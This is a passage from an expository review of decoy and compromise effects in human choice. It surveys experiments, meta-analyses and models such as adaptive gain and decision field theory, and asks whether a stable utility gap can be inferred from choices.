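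The result was the same. Across 135 participants, the target received between 49 and 51 percent of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, with 95 percent confidence, which is a shift of at most about 0.04 in log-odds from an even split. People chose the decoy in only 4.3 percent of trials, so they evidently recognised the worse film. The effect was no larger when they rated the target and decoy as more similar.

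### Shapes, layouts and reversals

Rath and colleagues propose a sixth condition, that a decoy must be asymmetrically dominated as a whole option, not only attribute by attribute. In direct comparisons, people should nearly always choose the target over the decoy but be about evenly split between the competitor and the decoy.

Rath and colleagues tested the idea with shapes. Earlier experiments had mostly used rectangles and asked for the one with the largest area. If the target and competitor have equal areas and the decoy is smaller, the decoy is worse than both. Rath and colleagues added star-like shapes and asked which would need the least extra sand to fill out into a square. When people compared two shapes at a time, they recognised more reliably that the decoy was worse than the target than that it was worse than the competitor. The difference in accuracy was 18 percentage points for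 stars and 8.5 for rectangles. When three stars were shown in a triangle, the target received 53.7 percent of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, a shift of 0.15 in log-odds. With three rectangles, it received 50.0 percent.

This would explain the films. Trendl's competitor had the same rating as the target, so it also beat the decoy by at least three points, and the dominance was hardly asymmetric. But the condition seems too strict as a general requirement. In Frederick and colleagues' first gamble experiment, 86 percent of people preferred the safe gamble (the competitor) to the risky one (the target) when the odds were numbers, and presumably at least as many would have preferred it to the decoy, a worse version of the risky one. The decoy still doubled the target's share. With numbers, it seems to be enough that people can see that the target beats the decoy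 on every attribute and the competitor loses to it on one.

The arrangement of the options on the screen also matters. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, review experiments that presented identical information in two kinds of table. People showed a decoy effect when each option had its own row, but the effect was weak or absent when each had its own column. In experiments with rectangles, placing them side by side mostly produced a decoy effect, while placing them in a triangle reversed it, so that the decoy made people less likely to choose the target.

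Rath and colleagues did not reproduce that reversal. They found no effect in either direction when they arranged the rectangles in a triangle, or when they reanalysed another experiment that had reported one. In a further experiment, they asked participants to rate the difficulty of the comparisons from 1 to 7. Participants rated comparing the decoy with the target as easier than comparing it with the competitor, by 0.71 points when the two shapes were level and by 0.41 when one was higher. Arranging the options in a triangle may make the target's advantage over the decoy less noticeable.

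More time to think does not seem to protect people from the decoy effect. Spektor and colleagues report that the effect grew when experimenters gave people longer to decide. In a set of eight experiments, the effect was reversed in the fastest choices and took its usual form in the slower ones. But Kato and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied on intuition, or whose mental resources were depleted, were more susceptible. The two sets of studies measure different things, since a person can spend a long time on a choice and still rely on an easy comparison.

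### A field experiment with subscription plans

Participants who chose between hypothetical patients or films paid nothing for their choices. Kato and colleagues looked for the effect among paying customers of pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans support artists through monthly plans. If an artist offers a basic plan at 300 yen and a better one at 500 yen, a third plan at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan would be a decoy for the 500-yen plan.

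The researchers randomly chose 7,584 artists with two plans and emailed them a suggestion to add a decoy, while another 994 received no email. Among the 3,952 artists with sales to analyse, only 4.4 percent of those who got the email added a decoy, compared with 0.9 percent of those who didn't.

To estimate the effect of a decoy, the analysis essentially divides the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in the share of artists who added one, which is only 3.5 percentage points. This multiplies any chance difference in sales by almost 30. For artists in the middle half of the sales distribution, the estimate is 5.75. Kato and colleagues describe this as a gain of about 5.7 percent, but the outcome is the logarithm of sales, so taken literally the estimate means a gain of more than 300-fold. The analysis found no significant effect among artists with the lowest or highest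 sales. It also assumes that the email affected sales only through the decoy, but a message about pricing could prompt artists to improve their pages in other ways. The experiment is weak evidence that decoys raise sales, and it does not give a usable estimate of the effect's size.

A comparison without randomisation comes closer to measuring a utility gap. Kato and colleagues compared 5,000 new purchases from artists who had added a decoy with 5,000 from artists who had not. Before the decoys were added, customers of the two groups chose the better plan over the basic one at similar rates. Afterwards, the log-odds of choosing the better plan were 0.54 higher where there was a decoy, about the same shift as in the ventilator experiment. The difference shrank by 0.38 for each artist a customer had bought from that month, so it was much smaller for active buyers. Artists chose whether to add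 a decoy, and may have changed their other plans at the same time. The decoy was also probably not dominated for everyone, because a fan who wants to support an artist may be glad to pay more for nothing extra.

### Two tests and two verdicts

How researchers count the choices can affect whether an experiment shows a decoy effect. Many recent experiments use two menus of three, one with a decoy for A and one with a decoy for B, and never present the pair alone. The researchers then calculate the target's relative share, which is its share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. If decoys have no influence, this share should average 50 percent over the two menus.

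In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) found two problems with common practice. One is that many researchers had added up the choices from both menus before calculating the target's share. Suppose the target beats the competitor by 30 choices to 20 on one menu and loses by 10 to 15 on the other. Its shares are 60 and 40 percent, which average to 50, so there is no effect. Adding up the choices gives 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, because the first menu has more choices. This error matters less for decoys than for other kinds of third option, since so few people choose a decoy that the two menus' totals stay about equal.

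The second problem is more relevant here. A relative share above 50 percent violates IIA, but it does not show a violation of regularity. For that, Katsimpokis and colleagues use the absolute share, which counts choices of the decoy in the total. Write D₁ for the decoy that favours A and D₂ for the one that favours B. Regularity requires

P(A | A, B, D₁) ≤ P(A | A, B)

P(B | A, B, D₂) ≤ P(B | A, B)

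The two probabilities on the right add up to 1, so the two on the left can average at most 50 percent. An average above 50 percent violates regularity, even though nobody observed choices from the pair. An average below 50 percent does little to show that regularity holds, because a low share on one menu can hide a violation on the other.

Suppose that on both menus 49 percent choose the target, 45 percent the competitor and 6 percent the decoy. The relative share is 52 percent and the absolute share is 49, so there is an effect on the first test but not on the second. When Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed four published decoy effects, three held up on the absolute measure. The fourth, from an experiment with rectangles, did not, because its interval ran from 48.2 to 52.6 percent. A published reversal also disappeared.

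The absolute share helps determine whether any random utility model could fit, while the relative share matters for estimating a utility gap, because the gap depends only on the ratio of the target's share to the competitor's. Frederick and colleagues tested the absolute share, and the estimated gap can change even in data that pass their test. In their hotel experiment, the target's share fell from 70 to 67 percent when a decoy was added, but the decoy took 13 percent, mostly at the competitor's expense, so the estimated gap rose from 0.85 to 1.21. That experiment had only 129 participants, and the gap did not generally move this way. Going by the rounded shares, it moved toward the target in seven of the 19 experiments and away from it in twelve. The laypeople and clinicians choosing who got the ventilator showed an effect on both the absolute and the relative share.

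### When to expect a distorted gap

On this evidence, a decoy is likely to distort the gap when the menu describes options by a few numbers, people can quickly see that the decoy is worse than the target on all of them, and the decoy still beats the competitor on one. Ventilator patients and numeric gambles fit this description, as do many product comparison tables. Placing the target and decoy side by side should strengthen the effect. With photographs, flavours or familiar films, a decoy is unlikely to shift choices toward the target, though a repellent one may shift them away from it.

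A strong existing preference protects the estimated gap less than the list of boundary conditions suggests. Suppose 95 percent of people choose A over B, and a decoy for B moves the gap by 0.53, as in the ventilator experiment. A's share would fall only to about 92 percent, which a small experiment would miss, but the error in the estimated gap would be as large as when A's share fell from 63 percent to half. A decoy did move a large gap in the numeric gambles. Only 14 percent chose the risky gamble without the decoy, and adding the decoy still moved the gap by almost 0.9, assuming that hardly anyone picked the decoy itself.

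How often people choose the third option does not indicate how large the error is. Near-duplicates distort the results by drawing choices away from other options, which is visible in the data, but people almost never chose patient D. An analyst who removed D from the records as irrelevant would have two sets of choices between A and B, one with a clear lead for A and one with a tie, and could not tell why they differ.

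## An extreme option: the pull of the middle

In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option to a menu can lead more people to choose the option next to it, which becomes the middle one. Unlike patient D, whom hardly anyone chose, the extreme option also attracts some people itself.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the pull of the middle before testing it. He reasoned that people who can't tell which option they value most will look for a reason to pick one, and that being in the middle supplies a reason. He had 372 students choose among products described by two attributes, such as a calculator's number of functions and its chance of needing repair. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it wasn't. In a logit model that allowed for how important each student had said the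 attributes were, being in the middle added about 0.63 to an option's utility.

Some of his menus listed a calculator battery that was out of stock. Students could see it but not choose it, so it could not take choices from the other two. Simonson and Tversky (1992) reported these results in *Choice in Context* alongside new experiments, many of which used pictures and prices from a shopping catalogue.

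| Estimated gap | Menu | First option | Second option | Third option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour battery over 14-hour | Pair | 57% | 43% | – | 0.28 |
| | Plus a 10-hour battery, out of stock | 66% | 34% | – | 0.66 |
| | Plus a 16-hour battery, out of stock | 40% | 60% | – | −0.41 |
| $240 camera over $170 | Pair | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| | Plus a $470 camera | 57% | 22% | 21% | 0.95 |
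| $150 cassette player over $40 | Pair | 49% | 51% | – | −0.04 |
| | Plus a $65 player | 43% | 9% | 48% | 1.56 |

The longer-lasting batteries were also more likely to corrode, so neither of the two in stock was better on both counts. Students preferred the 12-hour battery when the unavailable battery had the shortest life of the three, and the 14-hour battery when the unavailable one had the longest. The gap shifted by 1.07 between those two menus, even though the same two batteries were available in both.

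The $240 camera's own share rose by only seven points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap moved so much because the cheap camera lost more than half its share. No random utility model can produce this pattern under the plausible assumption about tastes described earlier.

### Disadvantages and excuses

Simonson and Tversky explain the effect by extremeness aversion. People compare the options with one another, and a disadvantage counts for more than an advantage of the same size. Suppose three options are equally spaced along a line, each step gains one unit on one attribute and loses one on the other, and losses count double. When only two neighbouring options are offered, each scores 1 − 2 = −1, so they tie. When all three are offered, the middle option scores −1 against each neighbour, for a total of −2. Each end option scores −1 against the middle and 2 − 4 = −2 against the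 other end, for a total of −3, so the middle option wins even though its attributes have not changed.

Explaining the cassette player results requires a further assumption. A new middle option should reduce the shares of both ends equally, but it reduced the cheap player's share far more than the expensive one's. Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern with dental insurance and binoculars, and concluded that people often avoid the lowest quality on a menu without much minding the highest price. They called this polarization. They had no firm explanation for it, but suggested that people see quality as the purpose of a purchase and price as only the means.

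Simonson attributed the pull of the middle to people's need to justify their choices, but the evidence for this is mixed. He told some students that classmates would see and evaluate their choices, and promised the others confidentiality. In a pilot study with 147 students, the pull of the middle was stronger among those who expected an audience. In the main study, the difference was only 2.6 points and not significant. A separate group of 100 students thought a middle choice was less likely to attract criticism but no easier to justify. Some described people who always choose the middle as "wishy washy" or as settling for mediocrity.

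When Simonson asked 21 graduate students to think aloud, most of those who chose the middle option gave its position as their reason. They also talked for longer and mentioned more often that the decision was hard. This is consistent with people being unsure of their preferences and settling on a safe answer. A later review by Simonson and two colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that avoiding extremes is partly an ingrained habit. If so, some people may do it with little thought about the particular products.

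### Cash and credit cards

Hung, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Swipe now, regret later?*, found that the middle option's gain depended on how people expected to pay, so an analyst cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount everywhere. They randomly assigned 420 students to a menu of two or three options, and told some they could pay only in cash and others only by card. The thermos bottles kept drinks hot for 24, 16 or 8 hours and held 1, 1.5 or 2 litres. The boxes of chocolates traded better taste against more flavours. All options for a given product had the same price, and the students had a chance of winning what they chose.

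With cash, adding the third option raised the middle option's share from 48 to 64 percent for the thermos and from 45 to 71 percent for the chocolates. With cards, the share fell from 55 to 47 percent for the thermos and from 55 to 50 percent for the chocolates, but neither fall was significant.

Converting these shares to log-odds requires knowing what they are shares of, and the paper is ambiguous about this. Here, B is the middle option, A is the original alternative and C is the new option. Hung and colleagues define B's share on the longer menu as relative to A and C, which sounds like its share of all choices. But they also describe the effect as a change in B's share relative to A, which would leave out the people who chose C. They don't report separate shares for A and C. The table shows how much the gap between B and A changes on each reading. For the share of all choices, it assumes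 that A and C split the remaining choices equally.

| Product and payment | B's share, two options | B's share, three options | Shift if C is left out | Shift if C is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermos, cash | 48% | 64% | 0.66 | 1.35 |
| Thermos, card | 55% | 47% | −0.32 | 0.37 |
| Chocolates, cash | 45% | 71% | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Chocolates, card | 55% | 50% | −0.20 | 0.49 |

With cash, the gap moved toward the middle option on both readings, by at least the smaller figure. With cards, the direction of the move is uncertain, because B's share of all choices can fall while its lead over A grows, as happened with the target in the hotel experiment. The difference between cash and cards is the same on both readings, 0.98 for the thermos and 1.30 for the chocolates, provided A and C divided the remainder in the same proportions under both forms of payment.

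Hung and colleagues think that paying in cash is more painful than paying by card, and that this pain draws attention to what each option lacks, making the middle option feel safer. Their data support this explanation less well than the paper suggests. On a seven-point scale, students rated cash as more painful than cards by 1.43 points for the thermos but only 0.28 for the chocolates, yet payment method made a larger difference for the chocolates. A further experiment with 480 online workers compared people who find spending painful with people who spend freely. The theory predicts a larger effect of payment method in the first group, but the effect was significant only in the second. Hung and colleagues still count this as support. The payments were also hypothetical.

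The effect of payment method is better supported than the explanation for it. The effect also appeared in an earlier experiment with 364 students and a USB drive, where the middle option's share rose from 48 to 69 percent with cash and fell from 51 to 48 percent with cards. A thermos is the same product however people pay for it, so an analyst who recorded only the menus and the choices could not know which correction to apply.

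### How far the effect generalises

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) pooled 142 experimental observations and found that people reliably favour middle options. But the size of the effect varied with the design of the experiment, by up to three times its average. It was smaller when people traded price against quality, and larger for practical products and for attributes not expressed as numbers. Decoys, by contrast, mostly stopped working when attributes were not expressed as numbers. The pull of the middle can also fail to appear, as in the ventilator study, where adding an extreme patient did not increase preference for the middle one.

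*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), an earlier version of the analysis, measured the effect in log-odds and found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants. On average, the middle option gained both relative to its rival and in absolute share (its share of all choices), but a gain in absolute share was less likely when experimenters added an option to a pair than when they compared two menus of three. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, similarly found a robust effect on relative shares and only a weak one on absolute shares. The compromise effect is therefore stronger evidence against inferring the difference in utility between two options from choices in a single menu than against random utility models in general.

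In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger menus. A larger menu often has several options near each end, so none of them looks especially extreme.

### Learning from the menu

Choosing the middle option can be sensible. Suppose someone who feels the cold about as much as most people is buying a first sleeping bag and doesn't know what the temperature ratings mean in practice. A shop stocks bags rated for 10, 0 and −10 degrees. If shops stock what their customers need, the middle bag is probably right for an average sleeper. If the shop had only the 10 and 0 degree bags, the buyer would have to guess between them.

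Emir Kamenica applied this idea to a model of a market in *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008). The uninformed shoppers in the model know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits those tastes. According to passages quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, a shopper who sees the whole product line can work out the best match. When fixed costs keep some products off the market, the shorter menu is less informative and the shopper has to rely on prior beliefs. Choices from the two menus can then conflict even though the shopper's tastes have not changed.

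Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much of the effect comes from such reasoning. They asked people where they thought the available products lay on a scale from low price to high quality, and used the answers to predict the context effect that inference alone would produce. The predicted effect accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories.

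Inference is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Simonson's questionnaires gave the range of each attribute across the market, such as 6 to 98 functions for calculators, so students didn't need to infer it from the menu. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment after showing everyone the same five cameras, including the three in the table, and adding the third camera still changed the gap. The payment results also suggest this, because people paying cash learn no more from a row of thermos bottles than people paying by card.

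The economist Amartya Sen (1993) offers a broader defence in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple if there are two. Another guest would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Both guests reverse a preference when a third option appears, but neither is confused, because the first is following a norm and the second has learned something about the host.

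Politeness can produce a compromise effect. Someone who wants as much cake as possible without taking the largest slice will choose the middle one of three, and will move up a size if a bigger slice is added. An analyst can account for this by treating a slice as a different option when it is the largest on offer. But relabelling options this way can account for any context effect. If a camera in the middle of a range is a different option from the same camera at the end, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, and no utility carries over from one menu to the next. The relabelling therefore needs a reason that the person choosing would endorse. Manners are such a reason for the cake, but it is harder to see why a camera would be worth more to its owner because the shop also had a more expensive one.

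### What a learned preference measures

Suppose the gap between the two cheaper cameras rose from 0 to 0.95 because people learned from seeing the $470 model that $240 is an ordinary price for a good camera. Then 0.95 is the better-informed estimate, 0 accurately describes what the same people would have chosen while knowing less, and the average of the two describes neither situation. A follow-up could help separate learning from the pull of the middle by showing people all three cameras and then offering only the original pair. A gap that stayed near 0.95 would suggest learning, while a return to 0 would suggest that the middle position had caused the rise.

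Even when a buyer's inference is correct, their choices can give a misleading measure of preference strength. A buyer who is certain of being an average sleeper will choose the middle sleeping bag every time. As with Savage's speedometer, the logit model would estimate an enormous gap between the bags, although the wrong bag might only leave the buyer slightly cold for a night. The choices show how confident the buyer is about which bag is best, but give little information about how much better it is.

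The inference also depends on why the options are there. Kamenica shows that a firm may respond to shoppers' reasoning by adding what he calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of excessive quality that loses money but raises demand for the firm's other products. Simonson and Tversky describe a similar case at the retailer Williams-Sonoma, which sold a bread-making machine for $275 and later added a somewhat larger one for $429. Few people bought the new machine, but sales of the original almost doubled. Simonson and Tversky attribute the increase to the favourable comparison between the two machines, not to shoppers learning what such machines normally cost, and as far as they knew the company hadn't planned it. The sales figures alone would look the same under either explanation, whether or not the company had planned the effect.

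A shopper who suspects such a tactic can discount the expensive machine, while one who doesn't will treat it as information about the market. Two people with identical tastes may therefore show different gaps on the same menu because they have different beliefs about who wrote it. If the shopper is unsuspecting, the menu's writer has a good deal of control over the result. In Simonson's battery experiment, the writer could make the 12-hour battery look like the favourite by listing a 10-hour one, or do the opposite by listing a 16-hour one, without having either in stock.

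## A map of third options: is there a stable value underneath?

Experiments on decoys and extreme options usually test a few positions that researchers pick in advance. In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) instead placed a third option at every position on a grid of price and quality, and measured how its position changed the choice between the same two kinds of house.

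The 358 American crowd workers first guessed the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs, seeing each house twice. The 231 whose guesses roughly matched those of an earlier group could go on to the main task, which was to rank three houses at a time from best deal to worst. The researchers now showed a rent they had set with each photograph. They used each person's guesses to sort the houses into ten levels of quality, and they sorted the new rents into ten levels of cheapness. House A was always at level 3 for quality and level 8 for cheapness, and house B was at level 8 for quality and level 3 for cheapness, so the two were equally good deals by that person's estimates. The third house could be anywhere on this grid of quality and cheapness, including positions where it beat both A and B. Because people ranked all three houses, the researchers knew how they ranked A against B even when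 the third house came first.

Participants could earn up to $32 or $45, depending on when they took part, and about two-thirds of that was a bonus for rankings that agreed with their earlier guesses. The analysis covers 189 people whose rankings were clearly not random. Most of them ranked over a thousand sets.

Despite the matching, people put B above A about 70 percent of the time, perhaps because guessing rents had drawn their attention to quality. They favored B more when the third house was somewhat worse than B on both counts, and favored A more when it beat B on both counts. The same pattern appeared around A, with the directions reversed. Extreme houses produced a compromise effect, but near-duplicates produced no detectable similarity effect. Each effect that appeared was about 3 to 5 percentage points. From a 70/30 split, that shifts the estimated gap by roughly 0.14 to 0.25, less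 than half the shift in the ventilator experiment. No menu offered A and B alone as a baseline, so the map shows how the gap varies with the third house, but not which third houses, if any, leave it unchanged.

Dumbalska and colleagues think the context effects have a single cause. People with a large decoy effect tended to have a large compromise effect too (a correlation of 0.72), and a weak or reversed similarity effect. When the researchers broke the participants' maps down into shared patterns, one pattern accounted for about 95 percent of the variation. That figure may overstate the evidence for a single cause, because a thesis chapter on the same experiment, *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, doesn't mention subtracting each person's average from the choice shares before this analysis. If the averages were not subtracted, the leading pattern would partly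 reflect how often people preferred B overall, which has nothing to do with the third house. The journal also published a *Correction for Dumbalska et al., A map of decoy influence* (2021). The thesis chapter gives the same main results as the original paper.

### Relative coding

The model that reproduces the map scores each attribute of a house relative to the average of the menu:

score of x on attribute i = 1 / (1 + exp[−(vᵢ(x) − mᵢ − cᵢ) / s])

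Here vᵢ(x) is the house's level on the attribute, mᵢ is the average level of the three houses, cᵢ is a bias, and s sets how gradual the curve is. The curve is steep near the average and flat far from it, so a difference between two houses matters most when both are close to the average. A house's utility is a weighted sum of its two scores. A logit model with a sensitivity setting then turns the utilities into choice probabilities. Dumbalska and colleagues call this the adaptive gain model.

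This worked example uses s = 1, no bias, equal weights and a sensitivity of 10. These are illustrative settings, not the fitted ones.

| Menu | Average quality | Average cheapness | Utility of A | Utility of B | Estimated gap, B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 8) and B (8, 3) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Plus a house worse than B (7, 1) | 6 | 4 | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.60 |
| Plus a house better than B (10, 4) | 7 | 5 | 0.485 | 0.425 | −0.60 |

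Adding the worse house lowers the average cheapness from 5.5 to 4. House B, at level 3, moves from far below the average to just below it, so its cheapness score rises from 0.08 to 0.27. House A was already near the top of the curve and can gain only 0.06. The average quality rises slightly, which slightly lowers both houses' quality scores. B's share of first choices rises from 50 to 59 percent, which violates regularity, even though the levels of A and B are the same on every menu.

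The model reproduced the map closely when fitted to each participant. It clearly outperformed models that divide each level by the menu's average or by its range. But two related models fitted just as well, one that raises the levels to a power before dividing and one that compares the options in pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people judge attributes relative to the menu, but weaker evidence for this particular equation.

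Experiments with gambles provide some support. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* describes an experiment in which people studied three gambles for eight seconds. One gamble then disappeared, and they had two seconds to choose between the other two. The decoys varied widely in their odds and prizes. A later study, *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns*, tested decoys in several positions and found that they changed preferences in all of them.

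If the adaptive gain model is right, a stable value exists at the level of attributes. The levels and their weights stay fixed, and an analyst who knows them can predict the choice from any menu. But the overall utility gap between two houses depends on the menu's average, even when the menu contains only those two. With the settings in the table, a five-level lead in quality is worth 0.85 in a pair and a nine-level lead only 0.98, so the gaps from different pairs don't add up as they do in the logit model. To get one number for how much better B is than A, the analyst would still have to pick a menu.

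### Three accounts of the choice as it unfolds

The adaptive gain model describes the outcome of a choice but not how the preference builds up moment by moment. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) sets out three models that do. In each, the attributes of the target and the competitor stay the same, and the context effects come from how the person compares them.

**Decision field theory.** At each moment the person attends to one attribute, and every option gains or loses according to how it compares with the others on that attribute. The running totals follow a rule that *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* writes as

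P(t) = S × P(t − 1) + V(t)

V(t) contains the latest gains and losses, plus noise. S determines how much of each total carries over to the next moment and how strongly the options suppress one another. Similar options suppress each other more.

A decoy loses most of its comparisons, so its total becomes negative. Suppression multiplies that total by another negative number, so the target gains. If the decoy is at −2 and the link to the target is −0.1, the target gains 0.2 at the next moment. The competitor is too different from the decoy to gain much. In the compromise effect, the middle option and each extreme suppress each other, so the two extremes tend to do well at the same moments and split the choices made then. The similarity effect can occur without suppression. Near-duplicates rise and fall together as attention moves between attributes, so they split the choices made when attention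 is on the attribute they are strong on.

In the linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for each option grows at a constant rate during each choice, but the rate varies randomly from one choice to the next. The first option to reach a threshold wins. Each rate depends on the option's advantages and disadvantages relative to the others on the menu. The model weights small differences more heavily than large ones, and disadvantages more heavily than advantages. The target's small advantage over the decoy therefore helps it a lot. Two near-duplicates each have a small disadvantage relative to the other, which hurts both. An extreme option has a large disadvantage relative to the opposite extreme, while the middle option has only moderate disadvantages.

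In **decision by sampling**, the person compares two options on one attribute, gives a point to the winner, and repeats this until one option is far enough ahead. A large win earns the same point as a small one. In a pair where each option is better on one attribute, each wins one of two comparisons. When a decoy is added, the target wins three of four, one against the competitor and both against the decoy, while the competitor wins two of four. When an extreme option is added instead, all three options win two of four. But studies of eye movements show that people compare similar options more often, and the middle option is the most similar to the rest, so it collects points faster. Near-duplicates earn fewer points because the differences between them are often too small to notice. In Noguchi and Stewart's simulations, a 10 percent advantage earns a point only half the time.

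Decision field theory implies that adding a second decoy, worse than the first, should boost the first, which would then suppress the target and reverse the decoy effect. Noguchi and Stewart thought this improbable, but nobody had tested it. They also report the criticism that the linear ballistic accumulator can predict a reversed decoy effect after small changes to the attributes. In 2018 they counted this against the model because no experiment had found such a reversal. Several experiments have since found one, which weakens the criticism.

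Noguchi and Stewart fitted all three models to the choices of 353 people, who each chose from three pairs and three menus of three. The decoy, compromise and similarity effects all appeared, and the models predicted the choices about equally well. The models differ in how they treat the size of an advantage, which matters for measuring preference strength. In decision by sampling, the distance between two values affects how often people compare them and whether they notice a winner, but every win adds one point. In the other two models, the amount of evidence added depends on the size of the difference. Because both kinds of model fit about equally well, these choices don't show whether people add up the sizes of an option's advantages or only count its wins.

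### What choices and response times can recover

A model can fit choices well even when its settings mean little. To check for this, researchers simulate choices from a model with known settings, fit the model to those choices and see whether the fit recovers the settings. Murrow and Holmes, in *A parameter recovery assessment of a wide class of evidence accumulation models*, applied this test to models of choice between two options and warned that each added feature makes recovery harder. Leakage, the rate at which old evidence fades, can be hard to recover from ordinary trials, so they also simulated a task in which the evidence changes direction partway through, as when a grid of pixels goes from mostly blue to mostly orange.

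Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2022), in *Decision Field Theory*, proved that final choices, however many are observed, cannot determine the theory's settings in a special case where the options don't suppress one another. For example, final choices cannot distinguish a person who compares the options for two moments and forgets nothing from one who compares them indefinitely but keeps only a third of the running total from each moment to the next.

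| Person | Average lead, in units of one moment's lead | Variance, in units of one moment's variance | Variance divided by lead squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moments, no forgetting | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Many moments, keeps a third | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 |

In this case the choice probabilities depend only on the last column, so the two people make identical choices. They also give the attributes identical weights. An analyst could recover what each of them cares about without knowing how their memories work. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who only wants the utility gap, but it doesn't hold in the full model, where suppression produces the decoy and compromise effects.

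Response times can separate preference strength from caution. In the simplest model of a choice between two options, evidence drifts toward the better one at a rate d, with noise of a standard size, until it reaches a threshold at a distance b on either side. The distance b represents caution. The choice log-odds are 2 × d × b, so choices reveal only the product of drift and threshold. A person with a drift of 0.69 and a threshold of 1 chooses the better option 80% of the time, and so does a person with half the drift and twice the threshold. But the first decides in about 0.9 seconds on average, and the second takes about 3.5. If drift reflects the utility gap, the first person's gap is twice the second's.

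Response times also help to tell the models apart. *Response-time data provide critical constraints on dynamic models* (2019) compared four models, including decision field theory and the linear ballistic accumulator, on data from 12 published experiments. Choices alone could leave the comparison inconclusive, so response times were critical. Dumbalska and colleagues could not use response times because their participants ranked three houses instead of making a single choice.

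Another approach is to vary which attributes people see as well as which options. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, prove that such choices uniquely determine the parameters of two models of attention. One of the models produces the decoy effect but cannot produce the compromise effect. In both, the parameters are how much attention each attribute gets and how the person ranks the options on it, so even complete data would not show how much better one option is than another on any attribute.

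### Stable values, seen imperfectly

One view is that people have stable values but either distort them when comparing options or don't know them precisely. If people distort their values, as in the adaptive gain model, context effects should persist however well they know the options, and one set of values should predict the choices on every menu. If they don't know their values precisely, the effects should fade as people learn.

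Andrew Howes and colleagues argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) that someone who judges values imprecisely does best by letting a third option influence the choice. Suppose a tenant is looking at flat A, flat B and a decoy, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The tenant cannot judge any of them directly but can see that B beats the decoy on every count. The better of two such flats is worth 2/3 on average, while the estimate for A is still 1/2, so the tenant should choose B. Without the decoy, A and B would have tied. A tenant who knew the exact values would ignore the decoy. The inference also requires the decoy to be a separate flat. If the letting agent had created it by copying B without the balcony, B's superiority to the decoy would be no evidence of B's value.

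The economist Paulo Natenzon's 2019 model extends this idea over time. People receive noisy signals about the options and find similar options easier to compare, so they learn early that the target beats the decoy. The decoy's effect disappears once they know the values well. Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang (2024) similarly tie the difficulty of a comparison to its trade-offs, so the easiest comparison is between a dominated option and the one that dominates it.

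Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues more for a stable mechanism than for stable values. In economic theory, utility summarizes consistent preferences, so inconsistent choices are a direct problem for it. Sripada instead claims that the brain represents how good each option is on a single scale, and that this representation helps cause the choice. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the value of things as different as food, money and attractive faces, and predicts how people trade them off. Such a mechanism could still assign the same option different values on different menus. Sripada classes decision by sampling as an ordinal model, and accepts that strong evidence for ordinal mechanisms in some domain would refute the common-currency view in that domain. The tie between decision by sampling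 and its rivals therefore matters somewhat for Sripada's view.

### Values made on the spot

The opposing view is that people often have no value for an unfamiliar option until they have to choose, and then work out a preference from whatever comparisons the menu makes easy. The estimated gap would then depend on the choice situation as much as on the person, and there might be no more stable value to recover.

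Noguchi and Stewart review some of the best evidence for this, from experiments inspired by decision by sampling. In one, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55 percent chance of 50p and a 15 percent chance of £1.50. The more prices on their receipt fell between 50p and £1.50, the more likely they were to choose the gamble with the larger prize. In another, the gambles' prizes came either from the set £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500 or from an evenly spaced set running from £0 to £500. £200 is larger than five of the seven amounts in the first set but only two of the six in the second. People's choices implied more sharply diminishing returns to money, and so more aversion to risk, with the first set, where most of the prizes were small. Noguchi and Stewart conclude that risk aversion is largely a property of the questions.

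Something could be stable even here. If people compare a price with remembered prices as well as those in front of them, any one menu has less influence on someone who remembers many prices. Noguchi and Stewart use this to explain why decoy and compromise effects are weaker among people who know the product. On their account, a price's rank among all the prices someone remembers becomes stable with experience, but it would shift if the person moved to a more expensive city.

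In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood tested whether experience with the options changes context effects. Crowd workers chose between small counting jobs that differed in the number of shapes per screen and the number of screens. One menu offered four screens of 12 shapes, three of 16 or two of 24. In some blocks people had to do the job they had chosen, so they could learn which kind they disliked less. If context effects arise only because people lack settled preferences, this experience should have weakened the effects.

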